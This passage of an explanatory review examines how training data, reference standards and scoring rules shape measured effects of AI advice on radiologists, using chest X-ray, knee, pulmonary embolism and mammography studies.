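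Images from ordinary patients can be harder to classify than those in a curated test set because ordinary patients often have several problems at once. RSNA's *Radiologists Outperformed AI in Identifying Lung Diseases on Chest X-Ray* describes a test of four commercial tools on 2,040 consecutive radiographs of Danish hospital patients with a median age of 72. The tools did worse on small findings and on radiographs with more than one finding. When they reported airspace disease, they were right only 40–50% of the time, although about a third of the patients had at least one of the three conditions in the study.

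### An AI trained on unbalanced data

The result depends on the images used to train the AI as well as those used to test the reader. If one class is much more common than the others in the training data (*class imbalance*), the AI may predict that class too often. Von Felten and colleagues tested how people respond to such an AI in a 2025 experiment that used symptom lists instead of images. The 46 lay participants diagnosed each fictitious patient with a cold, influenza or dengue, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own.

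The researchers trained one AI on equal numbers of cold, influenza and dengue cases. For the other, they removed 95% of the cold and influenza cases from the training data, so that dengue dominated. Each participant judged 60 patients with each AI. Because the researchers chose cases on which each AI was right exactly half the time, any difference in reliance came from the kind of mistakes, not their number.

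| | Balanced AI | Unbalanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Sum | 1.13 | 0.87 |

Participants largely stopped following the unbalanced AI, even when it was right. The two ratios sum to less than 1, so participants were no better than chance at telling its right advice from its wrong advice.

Their refusals may have been more sensible than they appear from the ratios. The researchers had told them that dengue was very rare, with only six locally acquired cases reported in Europe. But many of the patients shown with the unbalanced AI had dengue. Anyone who took the instructions seriously would have rejected most advice to choose dengue, and each rejection would have been marked wrong if the patient had it.

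The study also looked at *base-rate neglect*, the tendency to ignore how common a condition is. Participants chose dengue less often than colds, so the researchers conclude that they did not neglect base rates in that comparison. But their model puts the initial odds of choosing dengue over a cold at 0.63, or about 63 choices of dengue for every 100 colds. This seems like considerable neglect, given that the symptoms were chosen to be ambiguous and dengue was supposed to be almost unheard of.

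The balanced AI's advice made people less likely to choose dengue, while the unbalanced AI's advice made them more likely to. With the unbalanced AI, they also chose dengue more often as the session went on, even before seeing the advice for a new patient. If the same happens with images, a reader's initial answer to each image in a sequential experiment is not fully independent of the AI, because its advice on earlier images has influenced the reader.

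### Public collections of chest radiographs

Many AI systems learn from a few large public collections, and researchers often take test images from them too:

| Collection | Radiographs | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | 112,120 | 30,805 at the US National Institutes of Health |
| CheXpert | 224,316 | 65,240 at Stanford |
| MIMIC-CXR | About 377,000 | About 65,000 at a hospital in Boston |
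| Paediatric pneumonia set | About 5,900 | Children aged one to five in Guangzhou, China |

The first three sets come from large American hospitals, and software extracted most of their labels from radiologists' reports. The children's set is much narrower. Nearly three quarters of its images show pneumonia and the rest are normal, so an AI that always answered "pneumonia" would be right almost three times in four. Results from it provide little evidence about adults, or about children who might have some other disease.

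An AI system can also learn a *shortcut*, a feature that often appears with a disease in the data but isn't a sign of it. Doctors treat many cases of pneumothorax with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. A system trained on ChestX-ray14 can learn to recognise the drain instead of the air. Drains are easy for software to spot, and Cheplygina and colleagues trained a detector that found them with an AUROC of about 0.9.

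An AI that relies on chest drains to identify pneumothorax would do well on a test set with many treated patients, and readers who followed its advice would appear to benefit. But its advice would be least reliable for new patients, who have no drain because nobody has found their pneumothorax yet. Researchers can check for this problem by testing the AI separately on images without drains.

Combining image collections can create new shortcuts. If all the pneumonia cases in a set are children from Guangzhou and all the healthy cases are American adults, an AI can get nearly every image right by telling children from adults.

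The AI may also have been trained on the test images, or on other images of the same patients. ChestX-ray14 has an average of 3.6 radiographs per patient, so researchers who divide it at random by image will put many patients in both the training and the test data. The AI may then be right more often than it would be for new patients, which makes its advice look more helpful than it would be for them. Dividing the data by patient prevents this overlap. Overlap is harder to rule out with general-purpose models, whose developers seldom publish a full list of their training data, so unpublished hospital images are a safer test for them.

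Rare findings are a particular problem because their results may reflect the peculiarities of a single image collection. *Benchmarking Classification Tasks of Chest X-ray AI* (2025) tested AI on 52 findings across several public and private collections. Ten of these findings, including tuberculosis and free air in the abdomen, had a prevalence below 1%, and each of the ten was covered by only one collection.

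### Seven tools on the same patients

Even with identical images, a result for one tool may not apply to another. The 2026 comparison of seven companies' lung cancer software used chest X-rays of patients whom primary care doctors in Sheffield, England, had referred. All seven products had the CE mark, which allows their sale in Europe, and one also had FDA clearance, according to Hall. Only 72 of the 5,235 patients had a confirmed cancer that was visible on the X-ray. AuntMinnie's *AI devices vary widely in lung cancer detection* gives these ranges:

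| | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 20.8% | 77.8% |
| Specificity | 58.9% | 98.4% |
| Positive calls that were right | 1.5% | 28.4% |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.94 |

The sensitivities correspond to 15 and 56 of the 72 cancers. With so few cancers, each figure is imprecise, but chance can't explain a gap that large. The AUROCs differ much less than the sensitivities, so part of the gap probably comes from where each company set its threshold. Agreement between the tools on which patients to flag was also low, with a kappa of 0.24.

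The study tested the software alone, so it doesn't show how radiologists would have used each product. But with one tool, more than a quarter of the alarms they saw would have been real, and with another only about one in 67. A radiologist could reasonably learn to act on the first tool's alarms and ignore most of the second's, so we would learn little about over-reliance on one tool from an experiment with the other.

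Whether a tool outperforms human readers can also depend on the patients. HospiMedica's *AI Outperforms Human Readers in Detecting Lung Nodules on X-Rays* reports that products from Annalise.ai, Lunit, Milvue and Oxipit had AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93 for lung nodules, while human readers averaged 0.81. Three of these companies also had products in the Sheffield test, where four of the seven tools found fewer tumours than the radiologists had originally reported. The tasks were not identical, and the Sheffield radiologists had written their reports during normal work, when they could consider why a doctor had requested the X-ray.

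## How do class definitions and reference standards change the result?

A reader's measured accuracy depends on which findings researchers count, what kind of answer they ask for and whose judgment they treat as correct. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, radiologists were right 70.4% of the time on one measure and 90.1% on another. The same choices can change the measured effect of AI advice. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) reports a clear benefit when high-school students' readings of knee X-rays were scored against one set of labels, and a smaller, uncertain benefit against another.

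### Classes that overlap

A white patch on a lung can be called *airspace opacity*, *consolidation*, *infiltrate* or *pneumonia*. The first three terms describe what the image shows, and consolidation is the most specific of them. Pneumonia is a disease, a lung infection that can cause any of these findings.

Some lists of classes arrange overlapping findings in a hierarchy, while others put them side by side. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) note in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* that airspace opacity includes consolidation, edema (fluid in the lung) and atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) in the dataset from Agarwal and colleagues' experiment. ChestX-ray14 has separate classes for infiltration, consolidation and pneumonia, according to *A Review of Recent Advances in Deep Learning Models*. A reader who answers "consolidation" when the label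 is "infiltration" is marked wrong under that list, although both words may describe the same patch.

Pneumonia raises a further problem because an image alone may not be enough to diagnose it. Doctors also consider symptoms, such as cough or fever, and blood test results. When Cheplygina and colleagues compared several sets of labels for the same ChestX-ray14 images, they found almost no agreement on pneumonia beyond chance, and suggested that this was because the diagnosis needs clinical information. But agreement was just as poor for consolidation and edema, which are easier to judge from an image, so vague definitions or faulty labels probably also contributed.

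The AI's classes may not match the reader's. CheXpert gives one probability for "fracture", and the researchers displayed it for both rib fractures and shoulder fractures. If a patient has only a broken rib, the AI can correctly give a high probability of fracture, but the same number is wrong when displayed for the shoulder.

An average over many classes can hide opposite results. CheXpert's advice generally helped more when its probability was closer to the expert panel's, but Yu and colleagues found the reverse for consolidation and bacterial pneumonia. They warn against reading much into such patterns, because the AI may make its largest errors on particular kinds of patients. Still, a conclusion about chest X-rays in general need not hold for each finding.

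### Labels taken from reports

*Automated Radiology Report Labeling in Chest X-Ray Pathologies* (2025) describes how one program labelled the images in both CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR for the same 14 observations. The program worked largely from the section of each written report that sums up the radiologist's impression. Radiologists checked only a small sample by hand, 1,000 reports for CheXpert and 687 for MIMIC-CXR.

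Such a label can be wrong because the software misread the report or the radiologist misread the image. The report may also leave something out. A radiologist checking the position of a breathing tube may not mention an enlarged heart that the patient's doctors already know about, so the software can't extract that finding from the report.

Cheplygina and colleagues found at best moderate agreement between ChestX-ray14's labels and three sets of labels from experts who had looked at the images. Agreement was high only with another set that ChestX-ray14's creators released with it. The labeling software can't explain all the disagreement, since experts who look at the same image also disagree. In RSNA's *CheXpert chest radiograph test annotations (8 radiologists, 500 images, 14 classes)* (2019), agreement between radiologists varied by class and was high for pneumothorax and devices such as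 tubes.

Radiologists also hedge in their reports, with phrases such as "possible pneumonia". The software can label such a report *uncertain*, and researchers who need a yes-or-no answer have to decide how to count it. In an invented set of 100 radiographs, ten have positive reports, ten have uncertain ones and 80 have negative ones. A reader working alone reports pneumonia in nine of the positive cases, four of the uncertain ones and four of the negative ones. With AI advice, the reader reports it in eight of the uncertain cases, and the other counts stay the same.

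| Uncertain reports count as | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with AI | Effect of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 89% | 93% | +4 points |
| Negative | 91% | 87% | −4 points |
| Neither (left out) | 94.4% | 94.4% | None |

The advice made the reader more willing to report pneumonia in doubtful cases. This can look like a benefit, a harm or no effect, depending entirely on a rule the researchers chose.

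Language models can now extract labels too. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Accuracy of an Artificial Intelligence Tool for Pulmonary Abnormalities* (2025) used language models and search patterns to turn chest specialists' reports into a reference standard. Better extraction will reduce misreadings of the report, but it can't supply findings that the radiologist missed or left out.

### Why the same radiologists score 70% and 90%

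Agarwal and colleagues and Martin analysed the same 227 radiologists and used the same expert panel as their standard, but they measured different things:

| | Agarwal and colleagues | Martin |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | Two broad ones | 15, broad and narrow |
| Answer | Whether to recommend treatment or follow-up | Whether the stated probability is above 50% |
| Readings included | With and without AI | Without AI |
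| Correct | 70.4% | 90.1% |

The first figure includes readings made with AI, but this probably matters little because the advice had little effect on average. The list of findings matters much more. The two broad findings, airspace opacity and cardiomediastinal abnormality, are fairly common and often debatable. Martin's 15 findings include these two, but also pneumothorax, rib fracture, shoulder fracture and others that few patients have. Yu and colleagues note that radiologists do very well on rare findings because they correctly answer that the finding is absent.

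Suppose a reader is right 75% of the time on the two broad findings, and each of the other 13 is present in 5% of patients. If the reader simply answers "absent" to all 13 every time, their overall accuracy is:

(2 × 75% + 13 × 95%) / 15 = 92.3%

This invented reader is more accurate than the radiologists, who scored 90.1%, yet it detects no fractures or pneumothoraces, so high accuracy over a long list of findings is weak evidence of skill. Among the 140 radiologists in Yu and colleagues' study, sensitivity without AI ranged from 20.0% to 92.7%, while specificity ranged only from 81.5% to 99.2%.

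The 15 findings also overlap. A radiologist who overlooks one patch of pneumonia may be marked wrong four times for the same mistake, on pneumonia, consolidation, airspace opacity and whether the radiograph is abnormal.

The type of answer contributes too. A doctor may sensibly recommend follow-up for a condition that is probably absent. Since the radiologists seemed to count a false alarm about half as heavily as a missed condition, follow-up was worthwhile by their standards whenever:

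probability × 1 > (1 − probability) × 0.5

This holds for any probability above one third. If a radiologist gives a 40% chance of an opacity and recommends follow-up, but the panel decides there is none, the recommendation counts as wrong. In Martin's analysis, the same 40% counts as an answer of "absent", which is correct.

The three parts of the experiment suggest that this matters in practice:

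| Radiologists | Recommended follow-up | Correct decisions | Average probability error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 159 who read each case once | 27% | 74% | 22 points |
| 33 at VinMec, who read each case four times | 40% | 62% | 23 points |
| 35 who read cases alone, then again with AI | 23% | 79% | 21 points |

The VinMec radiologists look much worse than the others when measured by correct decisions, but they judged probabilities almost as well. They seem mainly to have been more willing to recommend follow-up.

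A long list of rare findings also makes the effect of AI advice look small. Yu and colleagues estimated that the advice raised every radiologist's sensitivity, by 1.9 to 11.8 percentage points, and changed specificity by −4.0 to +3.1 points. If a tenth of possible findings are present, a five-point gain in sensitivity adds only half a point to accuracy. Martin's average gain of 0.52 points is therefore compatible with a noticeable improvement in finding disease.

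The problem is even clearer in the dog X-rays that Fogliato and colleagues used, with 33 possible findings per image. Radiologists who immediately saw the AI's output were 91% accurate, but only 42% of the findings they reported were present according to the reference standard. The researchers chose these images because experts disagreed on them, so some of the apparent false alarms may have been reasonable readings.

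### Yes-or-no, graded and open-ended answers

The more answers a reader can choose from, the easier it is to be wrong. A guess will be right half the time on a balanced yes-or-no question, a fifth of the time with five equally likely grades, and almost never with free text. This is one reason the physicians in Xu and colleagues' skin study scored so much lower than the lay people.

A reader can also choose the wrong grade without affecting the patient's care. BI-RADS categories 1 and 2 both mean that a mammogram shows nothing suspicious, and categories 4 and 5 both usually lead to a biopsy. Suppose a reader gives the exact category for 60 of 100 mammograms, confuses 1 with 2 or 4 with 5 on another 30, and makes a mistake that changes care on the other 10. The reader's accuracy is 60% if we score the category and 90% if we score the decision.

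In their mammography experiment, Dratsch and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it gave the exact category, so their figures probably understate how often the radiologists would have correctly decided whether to recall a woman for further tests.

Probabilities avoid some of these problems, but researchers often convert them back into categories. Agarwal and colleagues divided their probability slider into labelled ranges, with "Unlikely" below 50% and "Possible" from 50% to 70%. A 50% cutoff therefore counts "Possible" as a yes, although software for labelling written reports might well classify the same word as uncertain.

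Combining several experts' grades can produce a grade that none of them chose. In *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload* (2024), three radiologists sorted radiographs into five categories, from 1 for normal to 5 for critical. The researchers used the majority's choice, or the average if all three differed. If the three chose 1, 2 and 5, for example, the average would be 2.67, which is closest to category 3.

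Open-ended tasks are closest to a radiologist's real work and hardest to score. The three radiologists in *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting* wrote whole reports, so there was no fixed list of findings to mark right or wrong. A scorer must judge whether an omission matters and whether two phrases mean the same thing. On the other hand, a report gets no credit for the dozens of rare conditions it correctly omits.

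### Who decides the right answer?

Each kind of reference standard has its own weakness:

| Standard | What it offers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist's report | Available for nearly every patient | Repeats that radiologist's mistakes |
| Expert panel | Evens out individual mistakes | Can't see what the image doesn't show |
| CT scan | Shows much that a radiograph hides | Only some patients have one |
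| Biopsy | Usually settles whether tissue is cancerous | Doctors only take one if they suspect disease |
| Follow-up | Can reveal disease that everyone missed | Disease may develop or clear up in the meantime |

Panels give more consistent answers than single readers. In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021) had six radiologists judge 1,100 chest radiographs for six findings, first individually and then in two panels of three. For every finding, the panels' majority votes agreed with each other more often than individual readers did. Agreement rose further for some findings when panel members also discussed their disagreements online. But two panels can agree on a wrong answer, for example about a nodule hidden behind the heart.

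Many researchers use fewer experts or don't report how many they used. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (2025) covers 167 datasets of eye images. Of these, 17% had one labeller, 26% had two, and 25% had three or more. The researchers didn't specify the number for the remaining third.

Doctors order CT scans and biopsies selectively, so a reference standard based on them can miss disease, even though these tests sound more reliable than opinions. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 50 have lung cancer. Radiologists suspect 40 of these cancers, and biopsies confirm them. Nobody investigates the other ten patients with cancer, so the records show them as healthy, and the radiologists' sensitivity appears to be 100% instead of 80%. If AI advice helps a reader spot five of the missed cancers, the study will count them as false alarms.

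Agarwal and colleagues used a panel partly to avoid this *selective labels problem*, since its five members read every patient's radiograph. Another reason was the lack of definitive tests. Apart from imaging, for example, only surgery or an autopsy can establish that a heart is enlarged.

When CT is the reference standard, researchers still have to judge which abnormalities are visible on the radiograph. In *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* (2026), the teams of radiologists who made this judgment had also seen the CT scans. A faint nodule is easier to see when you know where it is, so some abnormalities they called visible may have been practically impossible to find without the scan.

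The people who set the reference standard often have more information about the patient than the readers do. For *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* (2025), one radiologist labelled children's radiographs with access to their CT scans, laboratory results and medical history. This probably makes the labels more accurate, but anyone who sees only the radiograph will misclassify some children because it doesn't show all the information needed.

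In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, the panel had the patients' clinical history and CheXpert did not, which the researchers say set a higher standard for the AI. It may also have slightly favoured the radiologists who saw the history. If a note about a cough made the panel more inclined to see pneumonia, it would have made those radiologists more inclined to see it too, whether or not the patient had the disease.

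### Do different panel rules change the result?

Even with a fixed panel, there are several ways to turn its opinions into a yes or a no. Suppose three experts give a 60% chance of an opacity and two give 10%. Most of them think it is present, and the median is 60%, but the mean is 40%. Agarwal and colleagues count a finding as present when the mean is above 50%, so they would count this one as absent. If they lowered the threshold to 30%, they would count it as present.

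They tried that lower threshold and also replaced the panel with the average answer of the other radiologists in the experiment. These alternative yes-or-no standards agreed with the original in at least 88.9% of cases, and AI advice still brought no average improvement under any of them.

This is good evidence that the main result does not depend on one arbitrary cut-off, but not that 88.9% of the labels are correct. The alternative rules use the opinions of the same experts, or of other radiologists who read the same radiographs, so an abnormality that few people can see would be labelled absent under every rule. Some of the agreement is also due to chance. If two unrelated rules each classified a quarter of the cases as positive, they would still agree on 62.5% of them.

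The rules disagree on up to 11.1% of cases, which is also large compared with the effects in this experiment, often around one percentage point. This disagreement doesn't necessarily distort the effects. When a reader gives the same answer with and without AI, changing the label changes both scores equally, so it alters the measured effect only where the advice changed the answer. The risk is that people change their answers mostly on doubtful images, which are also the ones the rules label differently.

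Martin's results for individual radiologists were a little more sensitive to the reference standard. In his main analysis, radiologists whose calibration was one standard deviation higher gained 0.49 percentage points more from AI. The difference was 0.41 points when he used the median of the five experts as the standard, and 0.67 when he used the radiologists' peers. The conclusion stayed the same, but the largest estimate was about 60% larger than the smallest.

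### When the AI and the labels share a source

Baltay and colleagues directly tested how much the choice of reference standard can change a result. They asked 51 Hungarian high-school students with no medical training to judge whether 50 knee radiographs showed osteoarthritis. Each student read all the images with and without AI advice, 28 days apart and in random order. When they had advice, the students gave their own answer before seeing the AI's prediction, a confidence figure and a heatmap.

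The images came from a public repository, where experts had already graded them from 0 (no osteoarthritis) to 4 (severe). The AI was a small neural network trained on other images from the same repository. The researchers excluded images labeled grade 1 (doubtful) and picked the 50 so that the AI's predictions matched the repository's labels on 35 of them. One radiologist and two trainee radiologists then regraded the 50 images without seeing the existing labels or the AI's predictions, and they put 23 in grade 1.

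| Standard | Images scored | AI alone | Students alone | Students with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repository labels | 50 | 70.0% | 60.4% | 65.3% (p = 0.002) |
| New panel, without grade 1 | 27 | 77.8% | 78.4% | 80.8% (p = 0.178) |

Under the repository's labels, the AI was clearly better than the students and its advice helped them, but under the panel's labels, it was no better than they were. The advice also had no significant effect when the researchers kept all 50 images, whether they counted grade 1 as healthy (p = 0.841) or diseased (p = 0.271).

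Most of the benefit came from the 23 doubtful images. By the repository's labels, the advice led students to correct 116 wrong answers on these images and change 26 correct answers to wrong ones, raising accuracy by 7.7 percentage points. On the other 27 images, the gain was 2.5 points. The students therefore became better at guessing how the repository had classified borderline knees, which may not mean they became better at recognising osteoarthritis.

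Measured over-reliance also changed, although the students' behaviour did not. Students ended up agreeing with a wrong prediction in 15.6% of cases by the repository's labels and 7.8% by the panel's. Leaving out the doubtful (grade 1) images accounted for more than half of that fall. Without those images, every case of over-reliance was a missed case of osteoarthritis. When they were counted as healthy, most were false alarms (247 of 354).

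The experiment doesn't show that the repository was wrong. The new panel had only three members, who agreed poorly with one another. Their kappa was 0.18 on the five grades and 0.38 on the yes-or-no question, though their grades were usually within one step of each other. Their grades were also higher on average than the repository's, so they may just have been stricter. There is also no good evidence that the AI had learned the repository's mistakes. On the 28 images where the panel disagreed with the original label, the AI's answer matched that label 17 times and differed from it 11 times.

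Nobody used AI to produce the labels in that study. When people do, both the AI and the readers it advises can appear more accurate than they are. Suppose an AI system is wrong about ten of 100 images, and the experts who set the standard see its output and accept four of its mistakes. The AI scores 94% instead of 90%. A reader who classified those four images correctly without AI is marked wrong on all four. If the reader then follows the AI's wrong advice on two of them, the study counts both changes as improvements. The advice lowered the reader's true accuracy by two percentage points, but the study reports a gain of two.

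Some reference standards miss errors that the AI and the human share. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* (2023), a study of blood clots in the lungs, accepted every case in which the AI and the radiologist's report agreed. Two reviewers, who could see the AI's output, checked only the disagreements. Any clot that both the AI and the radiologist had missed therefore counted as a correct negative for both. The review of eye-image datasets describes a similar practice, in which researchers with a single human grader rechecked only the images on which the grader and the AI disagreed. Checking only disagreements saves a lot of work and does little harm if the AI and the radiologist rarely make the same mistake, but readers who have seen the AI's advice are more likely to share its mistakes.

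The remedy is to set the reference standard without AI. The three radiologists who sorted radiographs into five categories had no access to AI results, and the original reports they consulted were written without AI. Agarwal and colleagues' panel also judged the images without AI, and its members worked at Mount Sinai in New York, while CheXpert was trained using reports written at Stanford. If CheXpert had picked up habits specific to Stanford's radiologists, they would have lowered its measured accuracy, so this standard is unlikely to have favored the AI.

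## Do the experimental findings hold in clinical practice?

Some experimental findings hold in clinical practice. In both settings, radiologists accept most of an AI system's advice but differ widely in how often they overrule it. In a randomised trial with more than 100,000 women, breast screening with AI support found about 29% more cancers than standard screening. But the trial also used AI to decide how many radiologists read each mammogram, so it doesn't measure the effect of advice alone. Most other studies of everyday practice can't establish whether advice made radiologists more accurate, because nobody confirmed the correct diagnosis for most patients.

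### What is different at work

A radiologist in an experiment knows that no patient will suffer from a mistake, whereas at work a missed blood clot can kill someone and lead to a lawsuit. These higher stakes may make doctors check advice more carefully, but can also make them act on advice they doubt, as two radiologists in Kim and colleagues' aneurysm study expected to do.

Doctors in clinical practice usually know more about the patient than doctors in experiments do, which gives them better grounds for overruling an AI system that is given only the image. They also have less time. Radiologists in the German screening programme interpret hundreds of images a week, most without any sign of cancer, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Disease is much rarer than in most test sets, so a larger share of the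 AI's alarms are false.

Most experiments also last only a session or two. Someone who uses the same tool for years may learn where it goes wrong, or may stop looking for its mistakes.

### Five years with an AI that looks for blood clots

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, from January 2026, provides the best evidence on radiologists who have used one AI tool for a long time. It covers 117,063 CT scans that 389 radiologists in one American hospital system read for suspected pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lungs. Almost half of the scans date from before the AI was introduced, which happened at different sites between August 2019 and July 2022. When the AI detects a clot, it displays an orange alert and a preview of the suspicious area, usually after the radiologist has opened the scan.

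In the first year, radiologists rejected about 30% of the AI's positive calls. By the second year they rejected about 12%, and the rate then roughly levelled off. They accepted nearly all of its negative calls throughout.

The rise in agreement could mean that radiologists learned when the AI was right, or that they stopped checking. Here is an invented example with 100 positive calls, 85 of them right:

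| | First year | Second year, if they learned | Second year, if they stopped checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls rejected | 30 | 12 | 12 |
| Wrong calls rejected | 15 | 12 | 2 |
| Right calls rejected (missed clots) | 15 | 0 | 10 |
| Correct decisions | 85 | 97 | 77 |

The rejection rate is the same in the last two columns, but accuracy rises in one and falls in the other. Radiologists who stopped checking would miss fewer clots than before, but they would also accept 13 false alarms, and the blood thinners that treat a clot can cause serious bleeding.

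Radiologists diagnosed clots in 10.11% of scans before the AI was introduced and 10.25% afterwards, which also doesn't fit either explanation very well. The AI called about 10.7% of scans positive. If radiologists had simply begun to accept calls that they used to reject, their rate of clot diagnoses should have risen by almost two percentage points. A change in patients may have hidden the rise, since the share of scans from emergency departments went from 56% to 75%.

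The way radiologists used the alerts doesn't settle whether they deferred to the AI. Those who moved the cursor over its preview in about a quarter of cases agreed with 91% of its positive calls, compared with about 81% for both those who rarely looked at the preview and those who looked at it most. The researchers suggest that those who rarely looked ignored the AI, while those who looked most examined its evidence and found reasons to reject it. There was also no clear sign that tired radiologists deferred more. Radiologists rejected 15.4% of positive calls on night shifts and 18.5% on day shifts, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.12).

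Repeat scans provide limited evidence about who was right when the radiologist and the AI disagreed. Of 35,896 patients whose first scan the AI had assessed, 1,375 (3.8%) had another within 30 days. Where the radiologist had rejected the AI's positive call on the first scan, both called the second scan negative in 65.4% of cases and positive in 30.8%. These results don't establish that the radiologists had been right about twice as often as they had been wrong. The percentages imply that only 26 patients were in this group, and doctors presumably scanned them again because something still seemed wrong. In some of them, the clot may have formed after the first scan.

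Repeat scans are even harder to interpret when the radiologist had diagnosed a clot on the first scan and the AI had not. In 54.2% of these cases, both classified the second scan as negative. The first diagnosis may still have been correct, because treatment may have dissolved the clot between scans. Even when both had found a clot on the first scan, both found one on the second in only 36.1% of cases.

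### Does unassisted skill decline?

If radiologists stop checking the AI's work, their own skill may fade. To find out, researchers would have to test radiologists without AI before and after months of regular use, and compare them with colleagues who never used it. The pulmonary embolism study can't show whether this happened, because it has no unassisted readings from after radiologists began using the AI. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, radiologists' unassisted answers did not become more like the AI's, but those radiologists had used it for only a few sessions.

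The best-known evidence of a decline comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined 1,443 colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres, some before the centres introduced AI and some after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

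A drop of that size would matter to patients, but the study compared different patients in different months, so something other than AI may have changed. Colonoscopy also differs from reading an image because the doctor steers the camera, and a doctor who has come to rely on AI alerts may look less thoroughly behind each fold. A radiologist could become careless in a similar way, but the result is only indirect evidence about chest radiographs.

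### Draft reports in daily use

Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, studied radiologists in a 12-hospital system who could start from a report drafted by a vision-language model. They compared 11,980 radiographs that radiologists reported using a draft (82% were chest radiographs) with 11,980 that the same radiologists had reported before they first used the drafts. The average reporting time fell by 15.5%, from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds. Radiologists who didn't use the drafts became no faster over the same period, so a general change at the hospitals is unlikely to explain the improvement.

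Other radiologists rated 800 of the reports without knowing which had started from a draft. Their ratings showed no significant difference in clinical accuracy (p = 0.41), which fits the laboratory finding that drafts save time without clearly changing the quality of reports.

However, the ratings are too few to rule out a small rise in serious errors. Suppose half of the 800 reports were assisted, and drafts doubled the share with a serious error from 2% to 4%. The raters would find 16 such reports among the assisted ones and eight among the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. The raters also compared each report with their own reading of the image, so they could easily have missed whatever the first radiologist missed. Using the draft was optional, so radiologists may have used it more often for straightforward images.

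The radiologists edited the model's drafts before signing them, making about 31 word changes for every 100 words in the draft of a typical chest radiograph report and about 63 for other body parts. The model had roughly 0.2 billion parameters, which is tiny by the standards of late 2026. Drafts from a better model would need fewer corrections and would probably save more time, but radiologists might also check them less carefully.

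### Breast screening trials

The strongest evidence from everyday practice comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned women to screening with or without AI. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1–9, and two read those scoring 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The radiologists could also use the AI's output as they read.

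The final results appear in Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They include *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a negative screening and before the next one, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The group sizes below come from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, and the rates of cancers found are calculated from the other figures:

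| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that screening with AI found more cancers without more false alarms and needed about 44% fewer readings. There were 12% fewer interval cancers, but this could be due to chance because the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The result was still enough to establish that AI support was not much worse than standard screening, which was the trial's main aim.

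The rise in sensitivity is less impressive than it looks. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The rates imply that the AI group had about 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. If standard screening had found 76 more slow-growing cancers and prevented no interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have risen from 73.8% to 78.4%. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. It is somewhat reassuring that sensitivity rose for invasive cancers and not for in-situ cancers, which have not yet spread into surrounding tissue and are more likely to be harmless.

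MASAI can't show how much of the gain came from the AI's advice and how much came from its sorting of the mammograms, because the trial had no group with sorting but no advice. Taking away the second reader should, if anything, reduce the number of cancers found, so the AI's output probably made individual radiologists better at finding cancer. But the sorting may have helped too. In Norwegian data, the version of Transpara that MASAI used gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening. If the same was true in Sweden, and a tenth of mammograms received that score, about 5.6% of those mammograms showed a cancer that screening found, compared with about 0.1% of the rest. Radiologists who knew the score could concentrate on a small group of mammograms in which cancer was fairly common. Evans and colleagues' experiment suggests that readers miss fewer cancers under those conditions,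 even without any marks on the image.

The prospective study AI-STREAM comes closer to isolating the effect of the advice, because a single radiologist read each mammogram whether or not AI was available. With AI, radiologists found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.01 without it, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. This gain of about 14% is roughly half the relative gain in MASAI, though the two programmes differed in many other ways.

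AI can also help in screening without advising the first readers. In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the AI acted as a third reader that could send a case to a joint discussion. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this worked better than standard double reading. The result is evidence for using AI as an extra reader, but we can learn little from it about how the AI's advice affects a radiologist's own judgment.

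MASAI's gain in detection is also unusual. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis of more than a million examinations, found that programmes with AI detected cancer at almost the same rate as standard double reading (a ratio of 1.01). Many of those programmes used AI mainly to reduce the number of readings, so an unchanged detection rate counts as a success for them. Detection rose more in Germany (from 5.7 to 6.7 cancers per 1,000) and Denmark (from 7.0 to 8.2), but those comparisons were not randomised.

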